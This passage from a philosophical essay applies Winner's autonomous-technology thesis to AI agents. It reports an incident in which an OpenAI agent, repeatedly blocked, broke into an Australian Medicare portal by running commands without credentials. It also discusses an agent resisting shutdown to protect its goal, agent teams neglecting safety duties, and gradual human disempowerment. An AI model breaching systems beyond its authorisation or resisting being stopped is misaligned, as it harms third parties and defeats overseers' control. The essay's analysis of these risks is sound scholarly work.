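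James (2015), in a post to a historians' mailing list, noted that the bridges occupy only three paragraphs of Winner's essay. He thought the essay's argument that nuclear power needs a central government capable of authoritarian policing was stronger. That argument is much closer to *Autonomous Technology*, since it concerns what a large technical system requires of whoever runs it. In 1980 Winner called arguments of this kind "more troublesome and closer to the heart of the matter", but his critics spent far more effort on the bridges.

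### Feenberg's attempt to combine the two sides

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg took up the question of what technical systems require. In *Critical Constructivism*, he agrees with the constructivists that technology could have developed differently. He also accepts that industrial technology concentrated power in managers' hands under both capitalism and Soviet communism, which looks like evidence that this was unavoidable.

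Feenberg resolves the conflict by looking at where Soviet technology came from. The Soviets adopted machines and management methods from the West instead of developing their own, and the social choices behind those designs came with them. In Feenberg's account, the original choices were made by factory owners who wanted work that they could pace and control, and that unmotivated employees with little skill could do. He uses the term "operational autonomy" for managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Managers tend to choose designs that preserve this freedom. They may do so on rational grounds of efficiency, because their organisation has already ruled out solutions that would suit workers or neighbours better.

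This directly challenges Winner's use of the Russian revolution. Winner thought the new rulers kept the old apparatus because nobody could have modern productivity without it. On Feenberg's account, they kept it because they had copied it. The Soviet case cannot show which of them is right, since it includes no comparable industry built on other principles.

Feenberg's evidence that other designs are workable comes from public protest. The environmental movement, for instance, forced industry to make changes that engineers now treat as standard practice. These changes are substantial, but they were made to existing systems and do not show that workers could have built a different industry from the start. Feenberg also admits that the public almost always intervenes after a technology is in use. Winner had called this "barndoor closure" and thought it usually came too late. Feenberg is more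 hopeful, and the record of pollution control offers some support for his view.

### How much of the 1977 thesis the reply defends

Winner's charges about consequences and excluded groups were sound against the early SCOT studies, and the charge about excluded groups exposed a real fault in their explanations. His moral charge also holds against anyone who keeps strictly to symmetry. But all three charges could be true even if particular people firmly controlled technology. The utilities, for example, got the lamp they wanted, and consumers paid for it. The utilities' control explains that outcome without the idea that technology escaped human control.

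Of Winner's charges, only the one about deeper causes bears on his thesis, and others developed it in a direction he had not. Klein and Kleinman explain technical change by unequal resources, and Feenberg attributes autonomy to managers rather than to technology. Both approaches make the constructivist account more political and reduce the need for Winner's thesis.

Winner's argument still has force on unintended effects, which strong constructivists cannot yet explain well and which his concept of technological drift addresses. His reply gives much less support to reverse adaptation. A method's inability to detect a tendency in large technical systems is not evidence that the tendency exists, and in 1993 Winner still did not carry out the test he had outlined in 1977.

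## Whether AI agents make the metaphor literal

Winner discussed artificial intelligence in 1977, shortly after his account of the excuses made for Eichmann and Calley. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel had pointed out that reliable computers do only what people instruct them to do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, replied that this does not mean the programmer knows what will happen or deserves full responsibility and credit for it, because he may set up an evolving system whose limits he does not understand. Winner suspected that Minsky expected only good surprises, such as brilliant games of checkers. He asked what would stop an incomprehensible program from "developing a lethal edge", and answered that the programmer certainly would not.

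Winner's worry here was about responsibility, not malice in the program. If its makers cannot take full credit for what it does well, they cannot take full blame for the damage it does. Still, a program that acts in ways its makers did not choose is much closer to self-acting technology than a railway timetable is. AI agents are such programs, because they choose their own intermediate actions as they pursue a goal over many steps. Whether they make Winner's metaphor literal depends on which of at least four senses of "autonomous" is meant.

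### Four senses of "autonomous"

In the weakest sense, a machine is autonomous if it runs without an operator. Aristotle thought that masters would need no slaves if a shuttle could weave by itself, and Winner remarked that computer programs had made such instruments possible. AI agents are certainly autonomous in this sense, but so are thermostats, which people don't regard as out of human control.

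An agent also chooses its own means to a goal. To answer a question, it may search the web, write a program, or try another source when the first one fails, and the person who set the task may not know in advance which it will do. A thermostat has only one response to a cold room, and the snowmobile had no part in deciding how the Skolts herded their reindeer. It is close to literally true that an agent decides how to do its task, and one can accept this without supposing that the agent is conscious.

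Setting one's own ends is a much stronger condition. In Kant's philosophy, which Winner cites, a will is autonomous if it follows moral laws that it gives to itself, and heteronomous if external laws rule it. An AI agent gets its task from a user and its general dispositions from training that a company designed. People also get their aims from parents and schools, but they can still meet Kant's condition, which concerns whether a being can bind itself to a principle, not where its wishes first came from. Competence at a task is no evidence of that capacity. Training could also leave an agent with an aim that its developers never intended, but this is an in-between case because the agent wouldn't have chosen the aim either.

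In Winner's sense, an autonomous technology is a large technical system that nobody steers, so a single AI agent is too small to be one. The system would have to include the companies that build agents, the customers who come to rely on them and the governments that regulate both. It could develop in a direction nobody had chosen even if every agent in it did exactly as it was told.

### The Medicare breach

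In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. According to the transcript of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine online. The agent was repeatedly blocked and tried other ways to get the information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives more detail from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal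 program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

This is a serious case of autonomy in the choice of means. No source suggests that anyone asked for a break-in, and the agent switched targets and methods as each attempt failed. It is not autonomy in Kant's sense, because the agent was still pursuing the task people had given it. That task may have been an exercise, since OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorised access happened "during internal training and evaluation".

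Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing what it called misaligned model activity across billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

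It is only partly clear who answered for the breach. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company apologised for both the breach and its slow response. In November it remained unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Albanese called the direct effects minor, but his government announced a regulator with powers to penalise AI companies. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit this offence if a model it was responsible for developing did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that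 they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Winner would have recognised the argument that Burke wanted to rule out. He wrote that complex systems form "vast webs of extenuating circumstances", and there were several here. The researchers had asked for research, the security team found out two months later, and the agent cannot stand trial. But the proposed offence also exposes a gap in Winner's reasoning, which he took from Minsky. Both infer that programmers are not fully responsible from the fact that they lack knowledge. Under a law against failing to take reasonable steps, that inference fails, because a company can be responsible for not having found out.

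### Whether talk of AI agency hides people

Albanese explained the breach by saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like". Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio had warned against such language in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). They argue that when computer scientists call a program autonomous, they mean something technical about how it operates, but the public hears something like human free will. They also describe a "sociotechnical blindness", in which people talk about an AI system as if it were only software and overlook the humans who design, deploy and maintain it. Their argument renews the old demand to look for the people who control the machine.

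The breach gives them plenty of evidence. People at OpenAI decided to run a model without the usual safeguards, connect it to the internet, and rely on a review that came weeks later. Somebody sent the warning to a public inbox. OpenAI's apology nevertheless has "our models" as the subject of the sentence about unauthorised access, and the people appear only where the company says it should have handled its response better. An investigator who looked only at the agent would miss the decisions that could most easily have been different.

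In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that AI is itself an agent in determining its future. They argue that even without a perfectly obedient model, control can come from monitoring, audits, limits on access and other methods that engineers already use elsewhere. They also expect companies to want control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business. The Medicare case supports their claim about methods better than their claim about companies. Tighter limits on access might well have prevented the breach. But the harm fell on an Australian agency, and a company has less commercial reason to prevent errors that harm somebody else.

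The best reply to these writers is to accept all the human choices they point to and argue that people can freely build and start something but later be unable to direct it. Directing it also requires knowing what it is doing and being able to change it. OpenAI's staff could presumably have stopped the run in June, but they did not know there was anything to stop. The Kaiser was in much the same position in 1914, when he had the power to halt a mobilisation but lacked the knowledge to use it. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if one of the best-resourced laboratories could not see its agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

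This reply does not show that the agent was its own master, which the literal reading requires. The agent did not defeat an attempt to stop it, and people can build better monitoring. Human control lapsed in June because nobody was exercising it. That was a real loss of control, and it fits Winner's reading of *Frankenstein*, in which the maker's neglect causes the harm.

### A system with fewer people in it

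Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any machine rebelling. People influence economies and states by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work, and on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, has to take some account of what they want. If AI does most of this work, that reason disappears. People who earn less also spend less, so companies have less reason to make what those people need. Competition pushes each company and country to keep replacing people even if none of them likes the result, and losing influence in one area also weakens it in others. For example, an industry that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to lobby against laws that protect them.

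This is technological drift on a very large scale, but the argument differs from Winner's in how it treats the people inside the system. His large technical systems always included people, and he thought they had lost control of the whole. Kulveit and colleagues treat the same people as a remaining source of control, however weak, and ask what happens when the system no longer needs them.

Melman would have asked who owns the machines. If a few companies or officials still direct the AI, most people have lost power to them rather than to the technology. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the owners compete too, so any owner who slowed down would be replaced by one who didn't. That may be true, but Winner made a similar claim about the managers of technical systems and never tested it. Governments have sometimes restrained competition that harmed everyone, and we can't tell from incentives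 alone whether they would do so here.

The argument also depends on AI taking over the work. AI research is an obvious place to check this, because there the system would be building its own successor. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. The laboratory attributed one model's unusually strong results to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published by The News International in late November, reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains.

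The October report is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark because it gives a measurement rather than an impression. The two may not conflict, since he spoke some weeks later and AI can contribute a good deal while people remain necessary. But the 88% is the share of changes in which people took part, and it does not measure how much they decided. It might include both a programmer who corrected one line of a change and one who set its purpose. People were clearly still involved in most changes at DeepMind in October, but the figure does not show whether they were steering the work, which is what Winner would have asked.

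### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a small technical system with no people in it. The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

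The basic team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A developer could not have predicted how a team would behave from how capable its model was or from the team's result on the other task.

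Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer failures, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to about 4 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

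This closely parallels Winner's small cogs. Each coder kept to its own part, which is usually what a developer wants. The Medicare agent went beyond what its task allowed, while these agents kept too strictly to theirs. Training agents to respect boundaries more strictly could therefore reduce the first danger and increase the second.

The evidence for the mechanism is good but not conclusive. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Both tasks came from earlier work that had found a gap, so the results do not show how often teams go wrong in ordinary use.

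The remedies matter more for Winner's thesis. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for overall safety did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Similarly, when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ethical scores above those of a single agent.

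Responsibility can therefore disappear from a system whose members all mean well, as Winner maintained, even without any human weakness to blame. But someone who could see the whole team restored responsibility by changing the team's design. This favours the constructivists, who would expect the outcome to depend on how somebody arranged the work. However, a team of nine agents is easy to rearrange, and Winner's argument concerned systems so large that nobody can see the whole.

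### Taking the system apart

For those larger systems, Winner proposed temporary dismantling at the end of his book. He called it epistemological luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Groups would agree in advance to do without a chosen technology for a time and carefully observe the needs and discomforts that followed, which he compared to an addict's withdrawal. They could then decide whether to restore their old relationship with the technology or give it a different form.

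The method assumes that the technology stays passive while people experiment with it. A power network does, because it has no aims of its own. If a town disconnects itself, customers will complain and managers will lobby, but all the resistance comes from people. An AI agent could in principle resist too. Most goals are harder to reach if somebody switches off the agent pursuing them, so an agent that could foresee this and choose its own means would have a reason to prevent it. An ordinary task assigned by a person would be enough to give it that reason, even if it hated no one and did not set its own ends in Kant's sense.

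Agents need not have such a reason. Developers could try to train an agent to treat a request to stop as overriding its task. People who wanted to run Winner's experiment would then have to know before they began whether the training had worked, whereas his method was meant to produce understanding along the way. Winner retells how Victor Frankenstein destroys the unfinished companion he has promised his creature. The creature had sworn to keep away from mankind, but Victor realised that the companion might refuse "a compact made before her creation". With agents, the dismantling would have to start early, while developers can still safely test what happens when they try to stop one.
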